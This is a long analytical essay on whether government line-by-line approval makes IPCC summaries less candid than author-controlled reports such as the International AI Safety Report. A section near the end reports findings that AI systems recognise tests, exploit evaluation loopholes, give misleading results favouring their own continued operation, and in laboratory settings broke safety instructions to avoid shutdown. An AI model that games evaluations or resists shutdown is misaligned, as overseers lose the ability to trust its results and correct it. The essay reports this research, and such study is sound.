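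The rules do not explain why one person should have the final say. Pouget and colleagues come closest to justifying it. Much of the best research on advanced AI appears outside peer-reviewed journals, so someone has to vet each source, and do it again every year. They suggest that this might require letting scientists act independently. But they mean "a sizable group" of scientists, so their argument supports author control better than it supports a single decision-maker.

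A single chair can settle disputes quickly, but his blind spots can carry over into the report, particularly in tone and emphasis, where reviewers cannot cite a study that proves him wrong. Bengio also has influence beyond this report because he co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, as Mila notes. The 2024 rules provide no appeal against the chair's decisions and no procedure for appointing or replacing him. Governments cannot change the report's wording, but they can choose the person who decides it. The UK chose Bengio in 2023 and later agreed with the participating countries that he would stay on for 2025.

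## What do governments change in a summary they must approve?

Governments can change an IPCC summary through written comments on the government review draft, and again in the approval session. The differences between that draft and the published version come from both stages, so many of them might also have occurred in a report under author control, where governments can only comment.

### Most summaries grow

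In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared drafts and final texts of the eight summaries in the IPCC's fourth (2007) and fifth (2013–2014) assessments. They counted the words in the draft that governments received for comment and in the published version, leaving out figures and tables. All eight summaries grew, by between 17% (the 2007 summary on climate impacts) and 53% (the 2007 summary on mitigation). In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

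Delegates can block sentences, but the chapters are so long that a delegate who wants an example added can often find support for it somewhere in them. A chair who needs consensus will probably also find it easier to add a clause for one delegation than to remove a clause another delegation wants.

The extra words did not consistently make the summaries harder to read. Barkemeyer and colleagues had concluded that readability often fell after approval. Mach and colleagues repeated the test without chapter references, which distort measures of sentence length, and found that the Flesch readability score rose in four of the eight summaries. Most of the summaries also linked their ideas more explicitly after the changes.

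Mach and colleagues divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. In six summaries the ratio was 0.17 or less, which is at most about one word deleted for every six added. It was much higher in the 2007 summary on impacts (0.47) and the 2014 summary on mitigation (0.33), both of which had tense approval sessions. The researchers suggest that the tension may have led to the cuts. They also suggest that the authors may have rewritten these drafts so heavily before the sessions that delegates struggled to follow the changes, which added to the tension. The 2014 mitigation summary also lost three figures and ten panels that sorted emissions by countries' region or income.

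The researchers then looked at nine politically sensitive passages in the fifth assessment. Two concern Article 2 of the UN climate treaty, which sets the goal of avoiding dangerous human interference with the climate.

| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words in final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term variability and the "hiatus" in warming | Physical science | 54 | 128 | +137% |
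| Global economic impacts | Impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Cumulative emissions | Physical science | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Observed temperature rise | Physical science | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Box on Article 2 | Impacts | 445 | 593 | +33% |
| Approaches to mitigation, including ethics | Mitigation | 911 | 1,027 | +13% |
| Transformation, or fundamental change in response to climate change | Impacts | 163 | 153 | −6% |
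| International cooperation | Mitigation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on Article 2 | Synthesis report | 156 | 0 | −100% |

Most of the sensitive passages grew, some of them far more than the summaries they appeared in. When governments disagreed about a finding, they more often added text around it than removed it. The counts do not show whether the added text explained the finding or hedged it, or whether delegates replaced any sentences with weaker ones of the same length.

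The passage on international cooperation lost two thirds of its words between the government review draft and the final text. Mach and colleagues treat this as a case where governments failed to reach consensus, drawing on their own observations and published accounts of the session. That is plausible, but their word count can't show how much the authors cut before delegates met.

A topic's sensitivity does not determine whether it stays in a summary. Governments approved a box on Article 2 in the impacts summary after long discussion, and it grew by a third. Seven months later, the box on the same article in the synthesis report disappeared. Mach and colleagues think such differences depend a lot on how the chairs run a session.

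### One summary, change by change

Mach and colleagues listed every revision to the 2014 impacts summary, counting each at the smallest practical scale. They had the draft from just before the approval session, so they could tell which revisions came before the session and which came during it. Of the 886 revisions, the summary's authors made 598 before the session, after reading the written comments, and the other 288 came during it.

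The researchers assigned each revision up to two purposes from a list of eleven. Clarity fell from 20% of the purposes before the session to 13% during it, and scientific rigour fell from 18% to 10%. Policy relevance rose from 6% to 15%, and comprehensiveness, which includes adding examples, rose from 8% to 15%. Changes of emphasis and balance together rose from 12% to 17%.

Changes in the session also tended to be longer, making up a third of the revisions but 46% of the added length. Delegates often wanted the implications of a finding spelled out, or an example that mattered to policymakers. The summary's three long tables of examples passed fairly quickly, perhaps because the authors could easily add another entry.

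The category for how strongly a statement is qualified rose only from 5% to 6%, which suggests that governments did not use the session mainly to add caveats. But a delegate can weaken a finding without adding "may" or "likely", for instance by moving it down the page or putting a more welcome finding beside it. A coder could reasonably classify such changes as emphasis or balance. None of the eleven categories covers changes that protect a government's interests.

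Mach did the coding, and Freeman checked it. Three of the four team members, Mach, Michael Mastrandrea and Christopher Field, had edited the report whose summary they were tracing. They therefore knew why people had asked for particular changes, which an outsider would have had to guess from the two texts. But they also had a stake in finding that the process had improved the summary. That stake is unlikely to have biased the counts of words and revisions, which are hard to skew, but coding the purposes of the changes required judgement.

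Governments influenced far more than the 288 revisions made in the session. The researchers counted a revision among the authors' 598 if any part of it was already in the text before the session, even if delegates then reworked it. The authors also made many of their changes because a government had asked for them in writing. This summary had a low ratio of deletions, 0.12, so it is a poor guide to the sessions that went badly.

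### Who comments on what

Forty-two governments and the European Union sent 4,954 written comments, filling 576 pages, on the 43-page draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. In *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2025) matched 4,347 of these comments to 40 parts of the draft to see whether governments concentrated on passages that affected their domestic interests.

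Governments of countries with more oil wealth per person sent more comments, even after the researchers allowed for emissions, national income, scientific output, delegation size and whether English was an official language. An increase of one standard deviation in oil wealth was associated with about 1.2 extra comments on each part of the text. The model's predictions are rough for very oil-rich countries. For Saudi Arabia, it predicts about 13 comments per part, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 29. A later dataset by the same researchers, which leaves out some comments, includes 202 from Saudi Arabia, or about five per part.

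Their evidence on where governments comment is more convincing. Governments of countries with large industrial sectors were especially likely to comment on the parts of the draft about carbon capture and storage, which means trapping carbon dioxide and putting it underground. The parts about farming, forestry and land use drew comments from countries with large farm sectors or high beef consumption. A country one standard deviation above the average in industrial or farm output was about 40 percentage points more likely to comment on the matching topic. The difference was about 15 points for beef consumption and similar for small island states on carbon capture, but the island estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

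One headline in the draft listed carbon capture and storage "for remaining CO2" among the ways to cut industrial emissions. The quoted words implied that the technology was for emissions left over after other measures. Norway, a major oil and gas producer, asked the authors to delete those words. Saint Lucia, a small island state, asked for at least a footnote on the technology's possible drawbacks. The authors did not act on Norway's request.

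Bayer and Crippa say that commenting doesn't guarantee success and need not be obstructive. Governments of farming countries know about farming and may notice when a global summary gets local conditions wrong. The study shows that governments read a draft with their interests in mind, and one would expect the same of the nominees who advise the chair of the AI report.

### Which comments the authors accept

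In a later paper, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, the same two researchers (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) asked which comments succeeded. They compared the 2022 draft with the version its authors produced after reading the comments. They excluded comments from the EU, purely editorial comments, and any that made several points or referred to several passages, which left 3,646.

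Two research assistants coded whether the authors had changed the text to address each comment, in wording or in spirit, and whether they had deleted anything as a result. By this lenient standard, the authors incorporated 31% of the comments, and 8% led to a deletion, which could be a single word.

The researchers expected governments to have more of their comments accepted when the authors handling them worked in the same country. The summary cites the chapters behind each passage, so the researchers could identify the responsible authors. The raw figures loosely fit this expectation. The authors accepted 37% of the comments from the United States and Germany and 43% of those from Australia, all countries with many authors. But Belgium and Saint Lucia also did well, with few or no authors.

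The regressions compare comments on the same passage. Each additional percentage point of university-based authors from the commenting country raised a comment's chance of acceptance by 1.1 percentage points. Some countries write better comments in general because they have more staff or work in English, and the effect was 0.7 points once Crippa and Bayer allowed for each country's overall success rate. They estimated the British government's advantage at about nine points for a passage on energy demand, where 12% of the authors were academics working in the UK.

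The evidence on deletions is weaker. The effect was 0.4 points per percentage point of authors before the adjustment for countries and 0.2 after it, and the adjusted effect was only borderline significant. In a model better suited to yes-or-no outcomes, the effect was no longer significant. Crippa and Bayer nonetheless write in their introduction that the pattern holds "equally for additions and deletions".

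They attribute the pattern to career incentives. An academic who helps the home government may later gain an appointment, or research money if the report highlights their field. They doubt that governments pressure authors directly, because they found no significant effect for authors outside research, some of whom work in ministries. But the estimate for that group was 0.5 points, close to the 0.7 for academics, and it was not significant because it was less precise. So the data are not clear evidence that academics behave differently from officials.

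Expertise could produce the same pattern. A country that is unusually strong in research on energy demand will probably supply several authors for that chapter, and its government can ask other local specialists to help with its comments on the subject. Those comments will then be better than its comments on forestry, for example, and the authors will accept more of them on merit. The adjustment for each country's overall success rate doesn't remove this effect, because the advantage exists only in one subject. Crippa and Bayer controlled for a comment's length, readability and technical vocabulary, but not for whether it was right.

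### A caption about solar and wind

Crippa and Bayer treat the draft as approximating pure science and changes made for governments as a move toward politics, but one of their own examples shows why this is too simple.

A figure in the 2022 draft showed how fast several low-carbon technologies had spread. The United States pointed out that solar panels and onshore wind each had about 700 gigawatts of capacity in 2020, yet solar supplied 3% of the world's electricity and wind 6%. It asked the authors to explain the gap in the last sentence of the caption if the reason was capacity factor. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it would produce if it always ran at full power.

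The draft caption mentioned capacity factors only to explain why renewable sources in general supply a smaller share of electricity than their share of capacity, which does not answer the American question. The authors rewrote the sentence to say that, for the same installed capacity, wind produces "about twice as much electricity as solar PV". This matches the figure, where the two technologies had equal capacity and wind supplied twice the share of electricity. The IPCC's published caption in the full report keeps the new sentence almost word for word.

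This change improved the caption and serves no obvious national interest. In the dataset it counts as an accepted comment. The two chapters behind the figure had 24 authors, four of whom worked at American institutions, three of them universities, so the change also adds slightly to the evidence that governments have more success with authors from their own country.

The caption comes from a random sample of ten comments that Crippa and Bayer print. The report's authors accepted three of the ten. The UK found a phrase about expanding policies to cover all emissions unclear, so the authors deleted some text. India had the word "potential" removed from another passage, which could have mattered more. The authors rejected a request from Argentina, a big beef producer, to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options". They also declined to rewrite a projection of future warming that Saudi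 Arabia considered "policy prescriptive". In this small sample, the requests that look most political mostly failed, at least at the written stage.

### What the authors say, and what they did in an experiment

In late 2025 Crippa and Bayer invited all 1,201 authors from the fifth and sixth assessments to take a survey, and 225 responded. When asked why they had become IPCC authors, 60% mentioned visibility as a leading researcher, and about a quarter mentioned a track record for future academic or political appointments. Two thirds said that IPCC reports influence national research strategies and funding. Only 10% regarded the summaries as purely scientific. Almost half had faced a conflict between the report's integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard other authors describe one.

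These answers are consistent with the career explanation, but they do not show that careers affected how authors handled comments. The survey's response rate was 19%, so authors who already had strong views about politics in the IPCC may be overrepresented.

An experiment in the survey tested the idea more directly. Authors saw six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment, and decided whether to change the text. One comment, for example, was a request to lower "high confidence" to "medium-to-high confidence". The researchers randomly varied which government the comment appeared to come from, and in half of the cases it was the government of the country where the author worked.

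The 167 authors who took part in the experiment accepted about 54% of the comments from other governments and about five percentage points fewer of those from their own. This difference was in the opposite direction from the prediction and small enough to be due to chance. Authors who did not work in research seemed less willing to accept comments from their own governments, but there were only 19 of them.

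Crippa and Bayer suggest that the experiment left out two features of the real process. IPCC authors can check a comment against the full report, which gives them a reason to accept it, and they decide in teams, so nobody can trace a choice to one person. Both points are reasonable, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the results. They also calculate that they would have needed about 400 respondents to detect an effect of this size.

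The null result also fits the expertise explanation. In the experiment, authors judged the same comment under different national labels, so the quality of the comments could not differ between governments. If the label alone makes no difference, the advantage in the real data may come from what governments write. The experiment was too small to settle this.

### What governments argue about in the session

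The approval session is harder to study than the written comments because it has no verbatim transcripts, as Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Government participation in virtual negotiations*. Researchers rely instead on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

*The global politics of scientific consensus* (Hai, 2025) used the Bulletin's reports on six approval sessions from the fifth and sixth assessments to record which governments wanted to change each of 574 draft statements and which defended the draft. Most of the conflict was among the big polluters, rather than between them and the countries most at risk. Long-industrialised countries such as the United States were on one side and emerging economies such as India were on the other. A government's general stance toward the US-led international order, estimated from its record in the UN General Assembly, explained 48% of the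 variation in positions, compared with 13% for its total emissions.

Hai thinks this is because the science has become so certain that big emitters can no longer join forces to cast doubt on it. They argue instead about wording that would make one group of countries look more responsible than another. Consistent with this, governments on opposite sides clashed somewhat less over statements that the authors had marked as uncertain. The effect was small, and countries that rarely spoke, often small ones, appear in the data as moderates whatever they thought. The data also cover what governments asked for in the session, not what they got.

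### Separating comments from the veto

Governments make many of their changes to a summary through written comments, before delegates meet to approve it. In the 2014 impacts summary, two thirds of the revisions and just over half of the added length came before that meeting. Bayer and Crippa report that the 2022 mitigation summary grew from 17,359 words to 22,212 after the written comments. Their count comes from a version with tracked changes, so it may include deleted words.

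Governments also comment on the AI report, and author control does not prevent its writers from accepting a third of those comments or favouring requests from their own countries. The project does not publish the comments, so nobody outside it can calculate an acceptance rate to compare with the IPCC's 31%.

Even with such a figure, the comparison would be difficult, because a veto can affect the text before anyone uses it. IPCC authors may accept some requests to avoid a fight in the session, and these changes appear in the data as ordinary responses to comments. Bayer and Crippa's conference abstract, *Governments as Reviewers in International Cooperation*, reports that authors are more likely to make a change when the governments commenting on a sentence have similar interests, and have more freedom when governments want opposite things. This could mean that authors were preparing for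 the session, where a large group of objectors is dangerous, or that they assumed a point raised by several governments was probably a good one.

The IPCC's own chapters are a better comparison because governments comment on them too but can't veto individual lines. If authors accepted similar comments more often in the summary than in the chapters, the difference would be a rough measure of how much the threat of a veto influences them at the written stage. Little or no difference would suggest that the threat adds little at that stage. None of these studies makes this comparison.

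To measure what the veto adds in the approval session, a study would have to check which comments succeeded there after authors had rejected them in writing. Crippa and Bayer's coding stops at the revised draft, so it cannot show whether Argentina or Saudi Arabia later got what they wanted. The study would also have to weigh changes by importance, because a rewritten caption and a removed figure would otherwise each count as one change. Under author control, governments could still have objected to the emissions figures in the 2014 mitigation summary, but the authors could have published them anyway.

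## Does approval cost candour, and does author control secure it?

To judge whether governments made a summary less candid, one has to compare its sentences with those of the draft. Word counts cannot show this, because a longer text may be either blunter or vaguer. Three disputes, in 1995, 2014 and 2023, left enough of a record to make the comparison.

### "Appreciable" and "discernible"

In November 1995 delegates met in Madrid to approve the physical-science summary of the IPCC's second assessment. The authors had drafted a sentence saying the balance of evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on global climate. Delegates argued at length over the adjective and approved "discernible" instead, which Bert Bolin, then the IPCC's chair, had suggested.

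Saudi Arabia caused most of the delay. As Hughes recounts in *The Politics of Approval*, its delegation, led by Mohammad Al-Sabban, objected repeatedly while exchanging notes with the industry lobbyist Don Pearlman. The Saudis missed the small group where other delegates and the authors agreed on a wording, then objected to that wording in plenary. Ben Santer, the lead author concerned, lost his temper and told them they could have raised all this in the group. Al-Sabban replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". No other government held out with Saudi Arabia, and it gave way rather than appear in a footnote as the only objector.

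The approved word, "discernible", is weaker than "appreciable" because it describes an influence large enough to detect, while "appreciable" suggests one large enough to matter. It is arguably also more accurate, since the evidence came from studies that looked for a human pattern in the climate record against natural variation. The finding itself remained, and the threat of a footnote worked against the government that wanted to weaken it.

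### The figures deleted in 2014

The 2014 mitigation summary fared worse. Governments were then negotiating the treaty that became the Paris Agreement, and disagreed about whether to keep an older division between developed countries, which had binding targets for cutting emissions, and developing countries, which had none. The authors had drafted figures and text that grouped countries by region and by income. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) reports that these showed the most industrialised countries had contributed the most to climate change since the industrial revolution, but that in the previous decade their emissions had started to level off while those of upper-middle-income countries grew rapidly. Rich countries disliked the first finding and emerging economies disliked the second.

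The dispute had already appeared in the written comments. One reviewer called it "biased and factually incorrect" to say that developed countries bore much of the responsibility, because developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions since 1850. China complained that the draft dwelt on the years 2000 to 2010 and left out historical emissions per person. At the session, a contact group spent three days on the problem without resolving it. Delegates then deleted the figures (Hughes counts four, while Mach and colleagues count three and some panels of others), the accompanying paragraphs, and even the references to the relevant parts of the chapters. Opponents of grouping countries by income said they feared that policymakers would draw on the summary in the treaty talks, although such summaries are written for policymakers to use.

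The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, a coordinating lead author, lost most of a section on international cooperation at the same session. He complained in a letter to the IPCC's leadership, then published it on a blog with the deleted text. He accused governments of demanding changes on "purely political, as opposed to scientific bases", and of treating anything at odds with their negotiating positions as unacceptable.

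That July, the journal *Science* published three papers by people who had worked on the report. David Victor and colleagues, who republished the emissions data, objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists, after years of review, had agreed were robust. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, replied in effect that the authors had kept the summary consistent with the full report, so that it "remains scientifically credible". Navroz Dubash and two other lead authors wanted to keep government approval because it distinguishes the IPCC from "any number of technical reports".

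Victor, Edenhofer and Dubash can all be right, because they were writing about different things. Victor was writing about what had been removed from the summary, Edenhofer about whether the rest was true, and Dubash about why governments pay attention to it. A summary can be accurate and influence governments, and still leave out the finding those governments argued about most.

Christopher Field, who co-chaired the working group on impacts, defended approval in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, calling it "a little jewel" and the only place where scientists can "road test" their explanations on governments. He was discussing a study he co-authored with Mach and colleagues, which found that most summaries were longer and better connected after approval. Gabriel Chan, who worked on the mitigation report, said the study matched his experience but left out an important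 issue, how well the final summaries represent the full reports. Deleting a figure can make a summary less representative without making the remaining sentences less clear.

Stavins's later account in the same article is milder. He partly blamed the overlap between treaty negotiators and the people approving the summary, who had to agree quickly on material they were bargaining over elsewhere. "That may just have been an impossible task," he said. With Chan and others, he recommended giving delegates and authors more time together before a session.

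Field and Stavins were also describing summaries of different subjects. Field's covered the effects of warming on people and ecosystems, while Stavins's covered who emits, who should cooperate and on what terms. Governments have much more to lose from a chart that puts them in the group with the fastest-growing emissions than from helping scientists explain a drought.

### Fossil fuels in the 2023 summary

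The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives a mixed account of the session on the summary of the 2023 synthesis report, although fossil fuel producers are reputed to have damaged the summary. The Japan Times (2023) relied on the Bulletin when it reported that China, the United States and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that had "significantly altered" the summary.

The clearest softening concerned the cost of renewable energy. Denmark, backed by Norway and Germany, wanted to add that electricity from solar panels and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The authors then proposed, and the plenary approved, a statement that keeping "emission-intensive systems" may cost more than moving to low-emission ones "in some regions and sectors". This changed "is" to "may" and "many regions" to "some", and no longer named solar, wind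 or fossil fuels. The same paragraph does report that the unit costs of solar and wind energy fell steeply between 2010 and 2019, but it doesn't compare them with the cost of fossil fuels.

Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that Saudi Arabia opposed a sentence calling fossil fuels the "root cause" of climate change. The Bulletin attributes that phrase to a remark by Finland in the same discussion, and the Saudi objection seems more likely to have been a response to Denmark's proposal.

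Another change affected a headline about the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. The draft sentence covered emissions from existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure. Saudi Arabia successfully proposed limiting it to existing infrastructure "without additional abatement", meaning without further measures to capture or reduce the emissions. The approved headline says that these emissions would exceed the budget for 1.5°C. It no longer mentions planned infrastructure or the budget for 2°C, although both appear in a paragraph below it. Germany thought the new phrase sounded like a policy prescription. The phrase is accurate, because the projection assumes no additional abatement, but it draws attention to a remedy without any indication of how likely anyone is to apply it.

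Governments had sought such qualifiers before. Hughes counts seven recorded occasions in the 2022 session on mitigation when Saudi Arabia asked to insert "unabated" into sentences about cutting emissions. The New Republic compared the documents and found that the word appeared only occasionally in the full report, never in the 145-page technical summary, and prominently in the summary that governments approved. Governments do not go through the technical summary line by line, so this difference is good evidence that approval changed the emphasis, although the technical summary may well have made the same distinction in other words.

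The authors did not always oppose the compromises. One approved sentence describes a move away from fossil fuels without carbon capture and storage (CCS) to cleaner sources, "such as renewables or fossil fuels with CCS". ZNetwork treats this as a victory for Saudi lobbying and contrasts it with a scientists' draft that recommended phasing out all fossil fuels. That contrast is probably too simple, since IPCC authors are supposed to avoid recommending policies. The Bulletin also records that an author suggested the wording on renewables and CCS during the session, after Saudi Arabia had asked for text that governments had already agreed in 2022. Once a compromise is in an approved summary, it can become the safe wording for the next one.

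Germany, Norway and others then asked for more on the limits of carbon capture. The authors proposed a footnote with one sentence from the 2022 summary. Saudi Arabia insisted on the whole paragraph, which also covered the benefits, and got its way.

China's best-known change did little damage. Stars and Stripes reported that Chinese negotiators had successfully lobbied to delete figures for the emission cuts needed to limit warming, but had agreed to show them in an adjacent chart. According to the Bulletin, China proposed moving the numbers into a table directly below the paragraph. A busy reader may find them more easily there.

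The loss of a figure was more serious. France wanted the summary to include a diagram from the longer report that traced the path from emissions to warming. Fifteen other governments supported this, but Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it. India proposed adding a figure on historical and regional emissions, which revived the 2014 dispute. A huddle could not agree, and the diagram was left out. Jim Skea, by then a veteran of these sessions, said many authors shared the disappointment.

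Delegates also made the summary blunter in places. A draft paragraph on current policies gave a wide range for future warming, and the European Union pointed out that the best estimate was near the top of it. The approved text gives the best estimate first, 3.2°C, with the range of 2.2 to 3.5°C in brackets. India wanted to delete a sentence stating that carbon dioxide concentrations were the highest in at least two million years, but about twenty governments objected and the sentence stayed. In several places, delegates had "strong" cuts or "mitigation action" changed to "deep, rapid and sustained" reductions.

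Governments used the session to strengthen some of what scientists had written as well as to dilute it. Those that wanted stronger wording often got it when the science was general. They had much less success when a sentence compared energy sources or assigned responsibility, because a few determined delegations could hold out against it.

### What the chapters and the authors can protect

Defenders of approval often point out that material cut from the summary stays in the chapters. Pidcock confirms that this was true in 2014, when the country groupings also remained in the technical summary. Deleted material can also return in a later report. In 2022 governments removed a figure on investment needs from the mitigation summary, after what Climate Home News' *Saudi Arabia dilutes fossil fuel phase out language with techno fixes* describes as a dispute between the United States and China.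 A year later, a figure on the same subject appeared in the longer part of the synthesis report. The United States wanted to remove it because governments had not approved it in 2022, but it stayed with the support of China and Mexico.

For most readers, though, the chapters are a poor substitute for the summary, and the 2014 deletions also removed the references that would have shown them where to look. Truthout quotes a researcher as saying that the 2022 chapters had ample material on efforts to obstruct climate policy, and that the political process had edited all of it out of the summary. Someone who already knows about the subject can find that material in the chapters, but the summary is meant for people who don't.

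Governments have also tried to change the longer report. In 2023 Saudi Arabia asked for a sentence to be deleted from it because the sentence was no longer in the summary. An author answered that the sentence had been cut from the summary only for brevity. Switzerland added that the longer report does not have to match the summary, although the summary has to be based on the longer report. This is the right principle, and the authors had to defend it on the last afternoon of a session that was two days late.

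Authors can also protect the summary by refusing false sentences. Fielder Cook (2023), who observed the process, notes that scientists can reject suggestions that threaten the integrity of their research. At the 2023 session, for example, Iran wanted a mention of natural causes of warming, and an author objected that the contribution of natural causes was minimal. This protection has sometimes failed. At the 2007 session on impacts, a lead author reportedly walked out after delegates lowered the stated certainty of a finding because China and Saudi Arabia had objected, although accounts differ. On the whole, this protection seems to work well against falsehood, which is why even the angriest critics of the 2014 summary did not call it untrue.

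It does not protect a true sentence that governments remove. Defenders reply that an omission is not a falsehood, and that a 30-page summary of several thousand pages must omit nearly everything. An author made a similar point in 2023, when delegates questioned the choice of facts about recent warming.

The reply is fair when authors leave out a finding because others matter more, but not when they thought it important enough to include and governments removed it because it would hurt them in a negotiation. A reader of the 2014 summary could learn that emissions had grown faster after 2000, but not that emerging economies accounted for most of the growth. Every sentence was accurate, but the omission could still mislead policymakers about where emissions were rising. The 2014 deletions therefore clearly made the summary less candid.

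### Softening before anyone objects

Authors may also weaken a draft before governments see it. Hughes writes that the IPCC's leadership makes authors sensitive to the political context as they draft, and that they choose their key messages with the coming struggle over the text in mind. As noted earlier, De Pryck observed that some may censor themselves. If this is common, comparing the draft with the published text will underestimate how much approval reduces candour. It could even make approval look harmless, since delegates have little reason to change a draft that already avoids what they dislike.

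The record of 2023 contains hints that the authors cut text because they expected governments to object. France, Finland and Germany were surprised that all references to the Paris Agreement had disappeared from a passage in the draft they received for the session. Belgium asked why the authors had removed "political leadership" from a list of barriers to adaptation. Sweden and ten other governments wanted to restore a sentence from an earlier draft on feasible options already available. The authors had made all these cuts before the session opened, but they had also received written comments by then, so they may have been granting requests, anticipating objections or just saving space.

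The disappearance of a phrase about lobbying is equally hard to interpret. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* cites the journalist Michael Thomas, who found that a leaked draft listed "vested interests" among the factors limiting ambitious change, but that the final summary did not mention them. Thomas suspected that those interests had deleted the phrase. Its absence alone does not show who removed it, or when.

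Some evidence points the other way. The 2014 draft summary kept its income groups although governments had already fought over such categories when they agreed the report's outline, and its writers expected another dispute. Soft wording can also have a scientific cause. In 2023 Canada and France asked why the text now said that emissions in 2010 "have been estimated to be" higher than in 1990, when the 2022 text had said they "were". An author explained that newer research had increased the uncertainty; without that explanation, the change would have looked like timidity.

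Authors probably do soften the summary in advance, expecting government objections, but nobody knows how much. A researcher could get a better estimate by asking drafting teams, before an approval session, what they had left out and why, or by comparing early internal drafts of the summary with technical summaries by the same authors. The comparison of "unabated" is a crude version of the second method, but it cannot separate what authors conceded in advance from what delegates won during the session.

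### One AI risk in three texts

Author control removes the approval session and the need to prepare for it. If that secures candour, texts under author control should be plainer about unwelcome findings than texts that governments negotiate. One such finding is that AI systems sometimes behave deceptively, for instance by acting differently when they detect a test, and that people could lose control of them as a result.

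| Text | Who settled the wording | What it contains on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026, opening pages | Chair and writers | Models more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment" |
| UN panel's executive summary, July 2026 | Forty experts | "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking"; in laboratories, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown |
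| Statement of the AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Governments | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy"; nothing on deceptive behaviour or loss of control |

About sixty governments signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the UK did not. The statement commends earlier summits for their work on safety, but the only specific risk it promises to keep addressing is the risk to information integrity. It does not mention that anyone had observed a model misbehaving in tests.

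Both expert texts are more candid, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is blunter than Bengio and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that some of the risks they cover remain uncertain and "could be severe if they materialise". In its account of the report, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes loss of control as a "hypothesized" risk. The Panel's members write that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. They add that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results that would favour their own continued operation.

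Yet even the panel's summary avoids the word "deceptive", though Bengio spoke at the launch of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour", as Le Poidevin reports for Reuters. "Misleading evaluation results" may be more precise, since "deceptive" suggests an intention that is hard to establish, but it may also have been easier for forty people to accept. The panel's disclaimer describes the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every point. Experts who need one another's agreement have their own reasons to choose mild words. Another group of experts, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, did use the term, warning in a brief quoted by United Nations University that "AI deception" can lead to loss of control and "could pose significant global risks".

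The comparison is only suggestive. Governments wrote the Paris statement to announce shared aims, while the experts were writing assessments, so the statement would probably contain less about laboratory findings whoever had the last word. The texts also have different dates, and evidence on how AI systems behave grew a good deal between February 2025 and July 2026. The two expert texts are not independent, because Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other, and two of the senior advisers on the AI report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel. No government has gone through a scientific summary on AI line by line with its authors, so the table has no true counterpart to an IPCC text.

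The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is a further reason for caution. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the declaration, which mentions "issues of control" and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments later negotiated less plain language about the danger in Paris, even though the evidence had grown. The procedure was much the same, but the politics had changed, including what the host government wanted from its summit. A better test would have a group of governments approve one summary of an AI assessment while the authors separately published their own.

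### When nobody can overrule the authors

Author control also leaves some ordinary pressures in place. The writers of the AI report need governments to keep nominating advisers and to read the result, and those advisers comment on tone as well as facts. After the Irish nominee complained that the interim edition was too negative, the next edition opened more cheerfully, whatever the reason. Authors can also drop topics without a government having to ask. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition discussed. Bengio and colleagues explain the choice openly and point to other assessments that cover the rest, which the IPCC's delegates did not do for the country groupings in 2014. Still, readers who think bias is the most urgent problem with AI lose the report's coverage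 of it.

The opposite worry is that authors whom nobody can overrule may overstate their case. Bengio has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years and founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer systems. Anyone who finds those warnings exaggerated will notice that he has a leading role in both of the main international assessments. The finding about shutdown shows how overstatement could happen. Researchers usually design such experiments to put a model under pressure by giving it a goal that conflicts with an instruction. The UN panel's summary says only that this happened "in laboratory settings", and a minister may not realise how artificial those settings are.

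IPCC delegates do catch problems of this kind. In 2023 India objected to one panel of a figure on the projected impacts of climate change because it rested on a single study, with data mostly from temperate regions. An author suggested noting this in a footnote, and delegates then approved the figure. India was right to object, since the panel would have been an overstatement without the footnote.

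But India's point would have been just as good if it had been submitted as a written comment, and authors who control the text can still accept such comments. The AI report relies on criticism of this sort. Sayash Kapoor, a member of its writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, one of its senior advisers, are Princeton researchers who have argued publicly that fears of runaway AI are overblown. Company reviewers also read the draft, the writers have to report disagreement among experts, and they can correct a mistake in the next edition, within about a year. The best-documented error so far was also an understatement, as Bengio acknowledged in his note to the 2025 edition.

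Government approval would not remove a slant from the summary, and it would add the interests of whichever governments sent enough delegates and stayed until the end. An easier safeguard is to publish the reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, as the IPCC already does. Critics could then see which caveats Bengio and the writers rejected, and judge whether their reasons were good.

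## Does approval win governments' acceptance and use of the findings?

Most defenders of line-by-line approval accept that a summary can lose something in the session, but they think the loss is worthwhile because governments then treat the remaining text as settled. Christopher Field, who also valued the sessions as a way to test scientists' explanations, made this argument in 2015 with Vicente Barros, his fellow co-chair of the IPCC's group on impacts. In a passage that De Pryck quotes, they credited the sessions with creating "broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge on climate change".

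### From the approval session to the treaty talks

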